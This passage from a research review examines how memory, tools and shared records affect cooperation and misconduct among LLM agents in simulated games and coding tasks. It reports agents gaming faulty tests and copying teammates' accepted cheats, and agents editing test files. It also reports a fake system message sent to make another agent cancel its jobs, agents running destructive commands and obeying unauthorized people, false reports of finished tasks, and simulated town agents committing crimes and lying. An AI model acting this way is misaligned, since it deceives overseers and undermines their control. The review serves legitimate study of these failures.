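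De Marzo and colleagues had tested a similar explanation and rejected it. They asked models for the most frequent letter in nearly balanced lists of 501 letters. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which hardly follows majorities, was right 80% of the time, compared with 76% for GPT-4o. The researchers concluded that the weakening comes from the social framing of the prompt and not just from poor counting.

Itkin also asked GPT-4o directly which opinion was more common, and its answers did not get worse as the lists got longer. Itkin takes this as support for the perception account, but it fits the letter test at least as well. GPT-4o seems able to identify the majority opinion when asked for it, but not reliably when asked which opinion it wants to support. On either account, an operator could probably help large groups agree by showing agents a count of each opinion instead of a list.

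The two studies also define critical size differently. Itkin defines it as the size at which β falls below 1, while De Marzo and colleagues define it as the size at which β falls below ½ ln N, the threshold for unanimity. DeepSeek's β stayed at about 1.9 at every size, so DeepSeek has no critical size by Itkin's definition, and a majority of about 97% can persist in a group of any size. By De Marzo and colleagues' definition, its critical size is about 45.

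### What memory does to the method

The more an agent remembers, the more situations a researcher has to query it in. With two names to choose from, a naming-game agent that remembers up to H encounters can be in (4^(H+1) − 1)/3 different states, which is 1,365 for five encounters and about 1.4 million for ten. Nobody can list all the possible states of an agent that writes its own notes.

Combining correct measurements of single agents can also give a wrong prediction. Baumann and Starnini's agents reconsider a post each time another contact shares it. An agent tested separately in each situation might share a post with probability 10% when one contact has shared it and 20% when two have. If it decides afresh each time, the chance that it has shared the post after both decisions is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28%. An agent that remembers declining might decline again for that reason, and the true figure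 would then be lower.

The simulation therefore has to track each agent's past. We can measure how much of that past matters, at least in simple cases. Itkin gave DeepSeek controlled histories of past interactions and recorded how its attitude changed after a new one. The attitude moved 27% of the way towards the position it had just encountered, compared with 41.5% in a fit that ignored history. Earlier interactions together had 47% as much weight as the current one, and almost all of that came from the most recent few, so a short history would be enough to simulate this agent. This is encouraging for agents with a history window, but an agent with persistent memory may retrieve a note from months ago, which a short history would leave out.

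The right histories to query are also hard to choose in advance, because they depend on what the population does. Zheng and colleagues' method partly avoids this problem, since each query includes the agent's previous decision and a summary of its neighbours' decisions from the run itself. Baumann and Starnini suggest refining the fitted rule in steps, first with a separate response for each persona and then with one that depends on history, until it matches a full simulation. This still requires running a few hundred real agents, so it would save money only in going from there to millions.

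### Actions that no query covered

A fitted rule needs a fixed list of actions, and an agent with tools does not have one. The method can still work if the researcher cares about one outcome and can code it as yes or no, as El and colleagues did with written messages.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured such a response in coding agents. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test, which it could pass only by cheating in a way the instructions forbade. It could also open a record of its teammates' work. Among GPT-4.1 agents, 9% cheated when the record showed no accepted cheat, 86% when it showed one and 94% when it showed three. Although the agents' code varied widely, these rates form a response curve like the ones above.

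The curve is also strongly nonlinear, so predicting from the average number of cheats seen would be risky. If half the agents in a GPT-4.1 population saw no cheats and half saw three, about 52% would cheat. A model in which every agent saw the average of one and a half would predict about 90%.

Such a curve covers only the behaviour the researcher thought to count. If an agent used its tools to repair the faulty test or delete the shared record, it would change the situation for the other agents, and queries about the number of visible cheats would not predict that change. Researchers would have to watch agents use the real tools to find out which actions to count, and then measure how other agents respond to each action.

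## What does memory do to cooperation found in short games?

Many of the cooperation games described so far last only ten or twenty rounds, so the agents have little history to draw on. A deployed agent may deal with the same partner hundreds of times and keep a record of every interaction. In experiments with language models, a longer record has often made cooperation collapse, even though in theory memory should help, because agents that remember can reward and punish each other.

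### The condition for lasting cooperation

Suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and after each round they play another with probability δ. Each agent gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect, and an agent that defects against a cooperator gets T. Both agents use the grim trigger strategy, which *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) defines as cooperating until the opponent defects and then defecting permanently.

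An agent that keeps cooperating earns R in every round, for an expected total of R/(1 − δ). An agent that defects now earns T once and P in every later round, for a total of T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating pays at least as well if

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1 for T, R and P, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. At δ = 0.5, cooperating and defecting each earn 6 points on average. At δ = 0.9, cooperating earns 30 points and defecting earns 14.

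This threshold doesn't exist for agents without memory. Their partners can't react to a defection, so defecting earns more however likely another round is. If both agents remember one round and cooperate only when both cooperated in it, one defection leads to permanent mutual defection. In theory, one round of memory is therefore enough to make cooperation possible, and lengthening the history window from one round to eighty doesn't change the threshold.

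Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee cooperation, because two agents that always defect also have no reason to change. The condition also assumes that the agents don't know which round will be the last. If they know, they have no reason to cooperate in that round, because a defection can't be punished afterward. That removes the reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) notes that partly cooperative strategies can be beneficial when the number of rounds is infinite or unknown.

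A single accidental defection also ends cooperation under grim trigger. If two such agents each defect by accident in 1% of rounds, their cooperation survives ten rounds 82% of the time but a hundred rounds only 13% of the time. A ten-round game would make them look reliably cooperative. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) found that three older language models behaved roughly like grim trigger against uncooperative opponents, beginning with trust and then mostly defecting.

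### Up to eighty rounds of history

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of how the number of past rounds agents can see affects cooperation. The researchers ran seven models with downloadable weights in four games of up to 500 rounds. Two or three copies of the same model played together and saw between 0 and 80 past rounds. In the prompt, the researchers told agents that there was a 99% chance of another round and instructed them to maximise their long-run payoff and to reason before choosing. They repeated each condition three times.

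The four games were the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, the traveller's dilemma and a trust game. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each claim between 2 and 5 points. Both receive the lower claim, and if the claims differ, the lower claimant gains 2 points and the other loses 2. In the trust game, each player earns 10 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect, and one of the players can earn 20 by defecting against a cooperator. With these payoffs, the formula gives thresholds of 0.5 for the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, 0.25 for the traveller's dilemma and 0.625 for the trust game, all far below the stated 99%.

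Cooperation nevertheless fell as the window grew in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. The table shows some of the cooperation rates.

| Game and model | No history | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B | 47.4% | 92.1% | 23.4% | 20.6% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-120B | 42.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Public goods, GPT-OSS-120B | 0% | 75.4% | 23.1% | 4.0% |
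| Public goods, Llama 3.3 70B | 2.9% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Traveller's dilemma, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 25.9% | 88.9% | 34.7% | 8.0% |
| Trust game, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.2% | 50.8% | 32.8% | 6.9% |
| Trust game, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 5.3% | 98.0% | 90.2% | 98.3% |

Without history, most models defected most of the time, and with two rounds of history they usually cooperated much more. This mostly matches the theory, but the theory doesn't predict the decline in cooperation when models had more than two rounds of history.

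Liu and colleagues call the other ten combinations immune. Five of these are in the prisoner's dilemma, where only GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral 7B lost cooperation. Llama 3.3 70B was also immune in the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in the public goods and trust games, and Llama 4 Scout in the traveller's dilemma. Immunity therefore depends on the game as well as the model. GPT-OSS-120B always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma once it had any history, but almost never did in the public goods or trust games with 80 rounds of history. Someone who tested only the prisoner's dilemma, the most popular of these games, would have concluded that long histories don't reduce cooperation in most models.

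The labels are applied somewhat loosely. "Immune" combinations were meant to keep cooperation at or above 95%, but Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in the trust game has that label and fell to 90%. The 18 declines include Mistral 7B in the trust game, where cooperation fell only from 37.8% with two rounds of history to 34.8% with eighty.

Cooperation also doesn't fall at the same history length in every model. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma dropped from 85% with three rounds of history to 36% with five, while Mistral 7B's declined slowly over the whole range of history lengths. An agent in a ten-round game sees at most nine past rounds, so such a game would have revealed the drop for GPT-OSS-20B but missed most of the decline for Mistral 7B. All seven models are much less capable than the best current ones, which may handle long histories differently.

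### Why the longer record hurts

A longer window could reduce cooperation because long prompts confuse the models or because of what the record contains. To separate these explanations, Liu and colleagues kept the window in the trust game at 80 rounds but replaced most of the record with invented rounds of mutual cooperation, leaving only the most recent rounds real.

| Model | 80 real rounds | 78 invented and 2 real rounds | Window of 2 real rounds |
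|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.9% | 97.4% | 50.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.2% | 87.9% | 45.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.5% | 84.0% | 51.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4% | 36.3% | 28.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 34.8% | 45.4% | 37.8% |

Since the prompt was just as long, its length can't explain the collapse. The last column, from the main experiment, shows that all five models cooperated more with a long friendly record than with a short real one. A long memory can therefore support cooperation if the past was friendly. When half of the 80 rounds were real, most of the gain in cooperation disappeared.

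The amount of history in the prompt also affects how easily agents can return to cooperation after a series of defections. The last defection drops out of the prompt after two rounds of mutual cooperation if the window is two rounds long, but only after 80 if the window is 80 rounds long. Any retaliation in the meantime restarts the count.

Reasoning seems to reduce cooperation. Liu and colleagues reran the experiment with agents that gave only their move. With 80 rounds of history, cooperation was higher without reasoning in 17 of the 28 combinations, lower in four and the same in seven. Llama 3.3 70B rose from 6.9% to 100% in the trust game, but Gemma 3 12B fell from 53% to zero in the public goods game, so removing reasoning does not always help. Without reasoning, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in every round of the trust game for all memory windows from 1 to 80 rounds except the three-round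 window, where it cooperated 61% of the time. Results for several other models also break from their pattern at that window, so something besides memory may have differed in those runs.

Liu and colleagues also found that as the history grew, agents wrote less about trust and mutual benefit but about as often about risk and betrayal. In immune combinations, agents wrote more about the future. To test whether such reasoning causes cooperation, they fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 1,751 pieces of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation rose from 50% to almost 100% in that game, from 85% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma, from 35% to 100% in the trust game and from 17% to 96% in the traveller's dilemma.

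The model improved in three games that were not in the training data, which suggests that it learned more than which option to pick. But when the researchers selected reasoning purely for this style, 98% of it ended in a decision to cooperate, so the model may just have learned to cooperate. If so, it would be easy to exploit, and playing it against copies of itself can't show this.

Liu and colleagues also mixed agents that remember 2 rounds with agents that remember 80 in the three-player public goods game. The share of long-memory agents here plays the same role as the share of selfish agents in a composition threshold. Among GPT-OSS-20B agents, cooperation was 47% with no long-memory agents, 28% with one, 16% with two and 21% with three. Among Llama 4 Scout agents, it was 83%, 89% and 90% with zero, one and two long-memory agents, but only 46% with three. The largest drop came with the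 first long-memory agent for GPT-OSS-20B and with the third for Llama 4 Scout, though the results are very noisy because each condition had only three runs. For example, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation with three long-memory agents was 21% in this test but only 5% in the main experiment under the same conditions.

### A hundred agents that can move away

Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026), in *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors*, placed a larger population of 100 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash on a plane, where each played the prisoner's dilemma with everyone nearby for 500 steps. At each step, an agent chose whether to cooperate and where to move. It saw its last zero to three encounters with each neighbour, even if the two had been apart in between. In one version, the agents had randomly assigned personality scores.

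| Past encounters shown per neighbour | Cooperation with personalities | Cooperation without personalities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.9% | 96.2% |
| 1 | 26.0% | 83.4% |
| 2 | 13.9% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 7.8% | 50.9% |

Agents with personalities but no memory of past encounters gathered in large, stable clusters of cooperators. When agents remembered one past encounter, clusters kept forming and collapsing, and when they remembered three, they scattered and defected.

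Remembering a single encounter reduced cooperation among the agents on the plane, whereas some history usually increased it in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. One likely reason is that the prompt showed the agents on the plane every neighbour's current move even without history, so they could already respond to defectors or walk away from them.

The simulator also flipped 3% of the agents' choices at random. Agents without history had around 17 neighbours on average, so there was about a 40% chance that at least one neighbour's choice would be flipped in a given step, compared with 3% in a two-player game with the same error rate. Agents without a record forget an accidental defection after one step, while those with a record keep seeing it. Agents with more neighbours may therefore build up more grievances, even if everyone intends to cooperate.

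Comparing the columns suggests that memory amplifies existing differences. Hishiki and colleagues argue that agents with less agreeable or more anxious personalities start the distrust, which then spreads. With evidence from only one model, it is hard to tell how general this is. Their review of older work with simple programs found that longer memory helps cooperation in some studies, hurts it in others, and in still others has an effect that depends on the game and the network.

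### Windows, summaries, private notes and shared records

All the experiments above used history windows. Agents can also remember in other ways, and these need not have the same effect.

A summary is a short account of what happened. It may keep the judgement that a partner is unreliable but lose the details, or leave out a quarrel altogether. A private store holds notes or records that only one agent can read, while a shared record is text that many agents can read and sometimes edit. Both are persistent memory, but a summary persists only if the agent saves it in one of them.

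In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) tested private notes in Avalon, a game in which a hidden minority of evil players tries to sabotage missions. In each round, a leader proposes a team for the next mission and everyone votes on it. Five GPT-5.1 agents played 50 games in a row, with new random roles each time. After each game, every agent learned everyone's role and wrote a short self-assessment and a comment on each of the other players. In the next game, the agents read their last three self-assessments and all their earlier comments.

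The agents formed reputations and acted on them. Ellawela measured reputation by counting the positive words in the comments from the first 20 games. In the remaining 30 games, the two players with the best reputations got 150 places on approved teams, 46% more than the 103 that went to the two with the worst. The gap fell to 38% when Ellawela excluded cases where leaders picked themselves.

But these reputations may have been largely due to luck. The agents called Bob "straightforward" 27 times after games in which he was good and never after games in which he was evil, so a player who was good more often early on would collect more praise. Since the roles were random, that praise also couldn't help predict which side the player would be on next. Some agents noticed this and warned the others against relying on past games. The experiment shows that notes can influence choices long after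 the events they describe, but it doesn't show that they help agents choose better partners.

Ellawela also compared agents with and without notes in groups of 5 to 10, running ten games per group size in each condition. The evil side won 40 of 60 games with notes and 48 of 60 without. The difference may be due to chance and showed no clear trend with group size. Notes can carry reputations, but notes or conversation can also bring cheating into new tasks.

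*TerraLingua* (2026) tested a shared record that outlasts the agents. Each population began with 20 agents on a grid. They had to find food, and they could reproduce, give energy to others or take it from them. Each agent lived for at most 100 steps, but could leave behind written artefacts such as maps, plans or rules for others to read and edit. It also kept a short private summary, which it rewrote at every step. The researchers ran each condition five times for up to 3,000 steps.

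| Condition | Average time until the population died out or the run ended |
|---|---|
| Agents see only the current step and can read artefacts | 1,671 steps |
| Agents see the last 20 steps and can read artefacts | 755 steps |
| Agents see only the current step and can't read artefacts | 2,251 steps |

Agents with a longer history window again did worse, although here the measure was survival rather than cooperation. The researchers attribute the shorter lifetimes to the burden of processing more text, but Liu and colleagues ruled out that burden as the main cause of the worse outcome in their trust game. The researchers didn't test this simulation with the 20 steps of history replaced by friendlier ones, so it isn't clear whether the length of the history or its content shortened the agents' lives.

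Readable artefacts helped on some measures but not on others. Populations survived longest without them, but those populations also had the least altruism and the most aggression between individuals, according to a language model that labelled the logs. They also split into more groups and kept less collective memory. Shared records can also mislead. One agent posted a warning that food was scarce in the south, but wrote in its private reasoning that it aimed to keep others away. Every agent had a private summary, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of summaries.

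### When partners keep changing

In the games with two or three players, an agent's whole record is about the partners it is playing with now. In a large population, this is often not so, which changes the condition for cooperation. Suppose N agents pair up at random in every round, remember what each partner did, and punish only those that defected against them personally. With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, a defection gains 2 points now and costs 2 points at every later meeting with that partner. The expected number of such meetings is δ/[(1 − δ)(N − 1)]. Cooperation pays if this is at least 1, which gives

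δ ≥ 1 − 1/N.

The threshold for the chance of another round is 0.5 for two agents, as before, but rises to 0.9 for 10 agents, 0.99 for 100 and 0.999 for 1,000. The 99% chance of another round, which was far above the threshold for two agents, would be only just enough for 100 and too low for 1,000. If all the agents can read a shared record and everyone punishes a defector, the threshold returns to 0.5 whatever the population size.

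Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, studied the extreme case, where no two agents meet more than once. In their game, one agent can pay a cost c to give its partner a larger benefit b. They prove that if only the two agents involved see what happened, self-interested agents will always defect. If everyone can see the history, or if recipients report publicly on how their partners treated them, cooperation can last when δ is at least c/b. This is the same threshold as for two players, since here T = b, R = b − c and P = 0.

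Their experiments with eight models largely agree with the theory. Without public reports, six models never cooperated, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite cooperated 8% of the time, and GPT-4o Mini 36%. With public reports, cooperation rates ranged from 60% to 100%. DeepSeek-V3.1 reached 100% with reasoning and 94% without, so reasoning did not prevent cooperation here. When the game had a known end, models trained to reason mostly defected even with public reports, as the theory predicts.

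The format of the reports also affected cooperation. When Zhu and colleagues replaced written comments with a bare 0 or 1, cooperation dropped sharply unless the agents were told what the numbers meant. Even with that explanation, several models did worse than with written comments.

The experiments by Liu and colleagues don't show what a long history window would do in a large population where agents meet at random. With 1,000 agents, a window of 80 encounters includes the current partner less than 8% of the time. An agent might ignore what strangers did to it, so that the long record does little harm, or it might come to distrust everyone. A shared record could restore the threat of punishment, but if it fills up with old defections, it might also cause the kind of collapse in cooperation that Liu and colleagues found with private records.

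It is also unknown how many long-memory agents a large population can include before cooperation suffers. One such agent is already a third of a three-agent group, so the mixed groups can't show what happens when long-memory agents make up only 5% or 10% of a population. Hishiki and colleagues studied 100 agents, but within each run, all of them had the same memory window.

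## What changes when agents have tools and real tasks?

A longer memory changes what an agent knows, but in the games so far it did not change the moves available. The agent could cooperate or defect, or pick one name or another, and the simulator carried out the move immediately, usually without error and without using up any of the agent's resources. An agent with tools can do things that the experimenter never listed. Its commands can fail or wait in a queue, and it may be able to rewrite the records or rules that other agents depend on. Any of these differences can shift a threshold, and some make it unclear what quantity the threshold would apply to.

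### When "defect" is no longer one action

In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) put agents on a real job queue, which decides whose computing jobs run next on shared machines. One agent had submitted just enough work to fill the machines until its deadline. A second agent then arrived and could run nothing unless the first paused or cancelled some of its jobs. The first agent could give up one job or many, or negotiate by message. One Gemini agent, as the newcomer, sent a fake system message saying that the simulation had ended and that the other agent must now run a cancellation command. A prisoner's dilemma payoff table doesn't include this move, though the agents who received such messages generally recognized them as fake.

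The model that looked most cooperative varied with the action Cassel and colleagues counted. Grok 4.3 gave up places in the queue most readily, but it almost never comforted an agent that had received abusive code reviews or was stuck on a proof. Claude Opus 4.8 comforted its subagents most often but gave up fewer queue places than Grok or GPT-5.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most likely to offer practical help when another agent was struggling with a proof, doing so in 29% of sessions. Because these rankings differ, no single cooperation score from a small game could match all of them.

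The same action can also be harmless or harmful depending on the state of a shared resource. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four copies of a model each tried to keep their own electricity supply going. They could store energy privately, contribute to a shared reserve, cut their demand or request energy from the reserve. This is still a simulated game, but none of the four actions is defection in itself. All three models tested kept the reserve healthy when total demand was no higher than its peak refill rate, but drained it when demand was 10% or 20% higher. In the 20% case, early requests averaged 1.21 times the peak refill rate, so the agents were asking for roughly what they needed. The researchers calculated that even self-interested agents could have sustained the reserve if they had given enough weight to later supply.

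The threshold in this game is a ratio of demand to renewal. We can't restate it as a share of selfish agents, because the agents don't differ in selfishness.

Adding an action can also change how often agents take the existing ones. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models programming tasks in which at least one test contradicted the specification, so code could pass only by cheating. When agents could stop and flag the task for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

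Some models in these experiments edited the test files despite being told not to, much as if a player in the prisoner's dilemma could rewrite the payoff table. Zhong and colleagues blocked these edits by making the files read-only, but agents could still write code that recognised a test's input and returned the expected answer.

### Costs, delays and failed commands

Both moves in a matrix game take the same time, but actions on a real system take different amounts of time, and agents may respond to the difference. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (2026) reports that on one production computing cluster, agents were 2.285 times as common on the partition meant for tests as on the cluster overall. This is consistent with agents sending their work wherever it runs soonest. That choice is reasonable for each agent's own task, but many agents making it can crowd a queue meant for short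 trials.

Failed commands are a bigger departure from the games. Hishiki and colleagues modelled error by flipping 3% of moves at random, so an agent that erred still made a valid move. According to *HiveMind* (2026), when a coding agent's call to its model fails partway through a session, the agent has already used tokens and modified files, and it usually can't recover, so the task is left partly done.

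Errors on a shared machine also depend on what the other agents are doing. *ToolSched* (2026) describes how commands fail when a machine runs short of resources, and agents that don't know the cause may keep retrying and make the shortage worse. Suppose a machine can complete 100 commands a minute and its agents issue 105 new ones. If the agents don't retry, about 5% of commands fail each minute. If they retry every failure a minute later, the backlog grows by five commands a minute. After an hour, they are making 400 attempts a minute and 75% of them fail.

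One extra agent could raise the load from 100 to 105 commands a minute, and the system can stall even if no agent is selfish. A small game with a fixed error rate can't reveal this threshold, because its errors don't become more frequent as agents join.

In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents that had email accounts, persistent memory and the ability to run commands. Agents carried out destructive commands, used up resources without limit and obeyed people who had no authority over them. In several cases, they reported finishing tasks that they had not finished. They could also edit their own operating instructions, so an agent's rules at the end of a run might differ from those it started with. The study explored what can go wrong, so it cannot be used to estimate how often these failures occur.

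False reports make it especially hard to apply a threshold. In a common pool game, the simulator records exactly how much each agent harvested. But an operator who relies on the agents' own reports might count too many as restrained and believe the group is far from collapse.

### Cheating among coding agents

Vaid's experiments on coding agents are the most detailed test so far of how one agent's misconduct affects others when agents have tools. The response curve for GPT-4.1 described earlier came from these experiments. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and fixed the design and predictions of each experiment in advance. GPT-5.6 Luna powered about 80% of the agents.

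Each agent got a problem from ImpossibleBench and its own copy of the files. It had up to 20 tool calls to list, read and write files, run the visible tests, and submit its code with a note. Agents were instructed to abort and explain if they couldn't complete the task, so an honest agent could either submit correct code that failed the faulty test or report that the test was faulty.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 or 16 that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When single agents read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and didn't see the sentence. As with the bullet points in the prisoner's dilemma, a small change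 in the prompt had a large effect, although this sentence, unlike the bullet points, told agents something about the grading.

Among agents who saw a record of the system accepting a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The rate rose with the number of accepted cheats in the record, as the next table shows.

| Model | No cheats | One cheat | Three cheats |
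|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. In all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead.

For the three models in the table, most of the change comes with the first cheat. As with Willis and colleagues' programs, the effect of a larger group depends on whether agents respond to a number or a share, and it is unclear which these models respond to. If one visible cheat is enough, a single cheater could influence everyone who reads a shared record, even in a team of 4,000.

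An agent that sees a cheat accepted, for example in a programming task, may infer that the system tolerates cheating and also learn how to cheat. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting takes no skill, so a player who sees a defection learns only about the other player.

Seeing a cheat and seeing that it was accepted both seem to make agents more likely to cheat. When Vaid added a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. But disapproval didn't stop the spread. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. Agents also copied 48 of 84 cheats written by other agents, but only 11 of 84 written by the experimenters, so a study that relied on handmade examples would have found a much weaker effect.

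Agents could also warn each other, unlike the players in most of the small games. When an honest agent posted a warning about the faulty test in the team chat, it worked much better against a cheat that had no label than against one that the record marked as accepted. After the warning, 20% of agents copied the unlabeled cheat and 82% copied the accepted one.

The differences between models may not carry over to other kinds of coding work. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) also found that cheating spreads between coding agents. But in their direct tests, Claude Opus 4.7 often copied a teammate's cheats, while GPT-5.5 hardly ever did.

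### From small teams to networks and new problems

Vaid also tested whether cheating spreads in 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on one problem for five rounds and saw unlabelled code from six neighbours' previous round. Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round and 64 that always submitted honest code. On the first of two problems, 11% of agents cheated in the round after the planted agent first cheated, and 30% did three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

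The direction of the effect therefore held in the larger networks. It is harder to tell whether the size of the effect held, because the 94% came from records that marked the cheat as accepted. In a test that more closely matched the networks, agents saw unlabelled work by six teammates, one of whom had cheated. Without a warning, 61 of 80 agents (76%) cheated, and with one warning, 12 of 80 (15%) did. The 44% falls between these two rates, perhaps because it combines networks with and without warnings.

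The planted cheater can't have started most of the cheating. Only six agents could see its code, or about 3% of the 191 that Vaid had not planted, yet 11% cheated in the next round. Seeing honest teammates fail may also have prompted cheating. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none of those with an empty record. Honest failures were common in the networks, so cheating probably began in many places at once. The network experiment therefore shows that agents influence their neighbours, but not how few cheaters it takes to corrupt a network.

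On the second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Each agent worked on only one problem, so these were different agents from those on the first. The count fits four networks of 191 agents observed in four rounds, and because agents in a network influence each other, this is closer to four independent observations than to 3,055. Still, an effect that was strong on one problem was absent on another, with the same model and the same kind of network. Zhong and colleagues had found a similar contrast between sets of tasks. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks in a set that required fixing bugs in real software projects, and on 2.9% in a set of short programming puzzles. A rate of spread measured on one problem may therefore be a poor guide to the rate on another, even if nothing else changes.

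Two other experiments tested whether an agent that has seen a cheat will cheat again on a new problem. Both gave the agent an empty record for the new problem.

| How the agent reached the second problem | First record had an accepted cheat | First record was empty |
|---|---|---|
| Same agent, same conversation | 70% | 32% |
| New agent with the first agent's notes | 39% | 32% |

Seeing a cheat raised later cheating within the same conversation by 38 points. The difference shrank to 7 points when only notes passed from one agent to the next. With 168 agents per condition, a gap of that size could be due to chance.

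This is mildly reassuring about persistent memory, because notes are usually what a deployed agent keeps when it starts a new conversation. But the agents chose what to write down and may have left out the cheat. A memory that stored the accepted code itself would be more like the shared record, through which cheating did spread.

### Five simulated towns

Emergence AI, a company that builds agent software, gave its agents far more freedom than Vaid's, which had five tools and one task. It set up five simulated towns of ten agents each and ran them for 15 days. The agents had more than 120 tools, three kinds of persistent memory, live news and internet access. They needed energy to survive and could pass new rules with 70% of the vote. Four of the towns each used a different model for all ten agents, and the fifth mixed the four models. The table shows the results from the company's first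 account, *EMERGENCE WORLD*.

| Town | Recorded crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 (the town lasted about four days) |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 (all died within seven days) |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 |

These large differences come from a single run per row. The agents in a town react to each other, so one early incident can shape everything that follows. In the Grok town, one agent punched another within hours of the start, the victim hit back at once, and about an hour later a third agent joined in with threats and theft. Without other runs, we can't tell whether Grok towns usually develop this way or whether the early violence made this one unusual. The survival figures by themselves are very weak evidence that the model affects survival. If every town had the same 50% chance of dying out regardless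 of model, exactly two of the four single-model towns would die out 37.5% of the time.

Emergence AI ran each configuration several times and reports that the overall pattern was consistent. Five runs of each town that all ended alike would be good evidence of a difference between models, but neither the first account nor the later paper, *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), gives the number of runs or how much they varied. Their counts for the mixed town also differ, with 352 crimes in the first account and 237 explicit violations in the paper. The company states that it is not making causal claims about the models.

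Some of the difference in crime counts between models may also reflect how they handle contradictory instructions. Akkil and colleagues told agents that they could gain influence by punching or intimidating others, but also that violence is criminal. They told the agent acting as conflict mediator to create real stakes through physical confrontations, among other means. The models ranked differently on other kinds of misconduct. The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed deception, with 18 messages in which agents falsely claimed to have run out of credits. Many of these repeated the same claim to different agents, so there were fewer than 18 separate lies.

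The agents' power to change their own world mattered less than one might expect. The Claude town added 32 articles to its constitution, with 98% of votes in favour. Across all five towns, agents created only two new tools and used them nine times in total.

Emergence AI also concludes that agent societies reach tipping points instead of declining gradually, but its data are weak evidence for this. Crime in the Gemini town rose almost in a straight line, and in the mixed town it levelled off when seven of the ten agents died. The company also didn't test for a threshold by varying the number of aggressive agents or any other quantity.

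The mixed town is more informative about whether behaviour in single-model groups carries over to groups that include other models. The table shows violations as a percentage of all actions.

| Model | Single-model town | Mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

The company emphasises that Claude agents turned to crime in the mixed town, and suggests that safe agents can learn unsafe norms from others. The evidence is three acts by one Claude agent. After a Gemini agent burned down its home twice, the Claude agent threatened that agent once and stole from it twice. This looks more like retaliation than learning a new norm. Nobody committed arson in the Claude town, so we can't learn from that town how a Claude agent responds to arson.

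Grok's change is much larger. Akkil and colleagues attribute it to the other agents restraining Grok, but the roles changed too. In the Grok town, the conflict mediator and the resource strategist were both involved in the first day's fights. In the mixed town, Gemini agents had those roles. A cleaner test would keep a Grok agent in the same role, change only the other agents' models, and repeat this over many runs.

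In the mixed town, Gemini agents committed violations at roughly ten times the rate of Grok agents, and two of the three Gemini agents committed 91% of all violations. From the single-model towns alone, one would have expected Grok and Gemini agents to be about equally violent.

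## Do scores in simple games predict behaviour in realistic tasks?

On the shared job queue and in the simulated towns, the same model could look cooperative by one measure and not by another. Games cost much less to run than real work, so a game score could still be useful if it predicted even roughly how a model behaves in that work. Economists have argued for almost twenty years about whether games predict what people do outside them.

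### The dispute over human players

In *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?*, Levitt and List (2007) gave six reasons why people may behave differently in a laboratory game than outside it. Experimenters watch the players, the players are unlikely to stay anonymous, and the experimenters can't fully control the context. The stakes are different, the volunteers differ from the people who make such decisions in ordinary life, and the game restricts what players can do and for how long. According to Chicago Booth's *The Science of Economics*, Levitt and List expected games with small stakes to overstate generosity.

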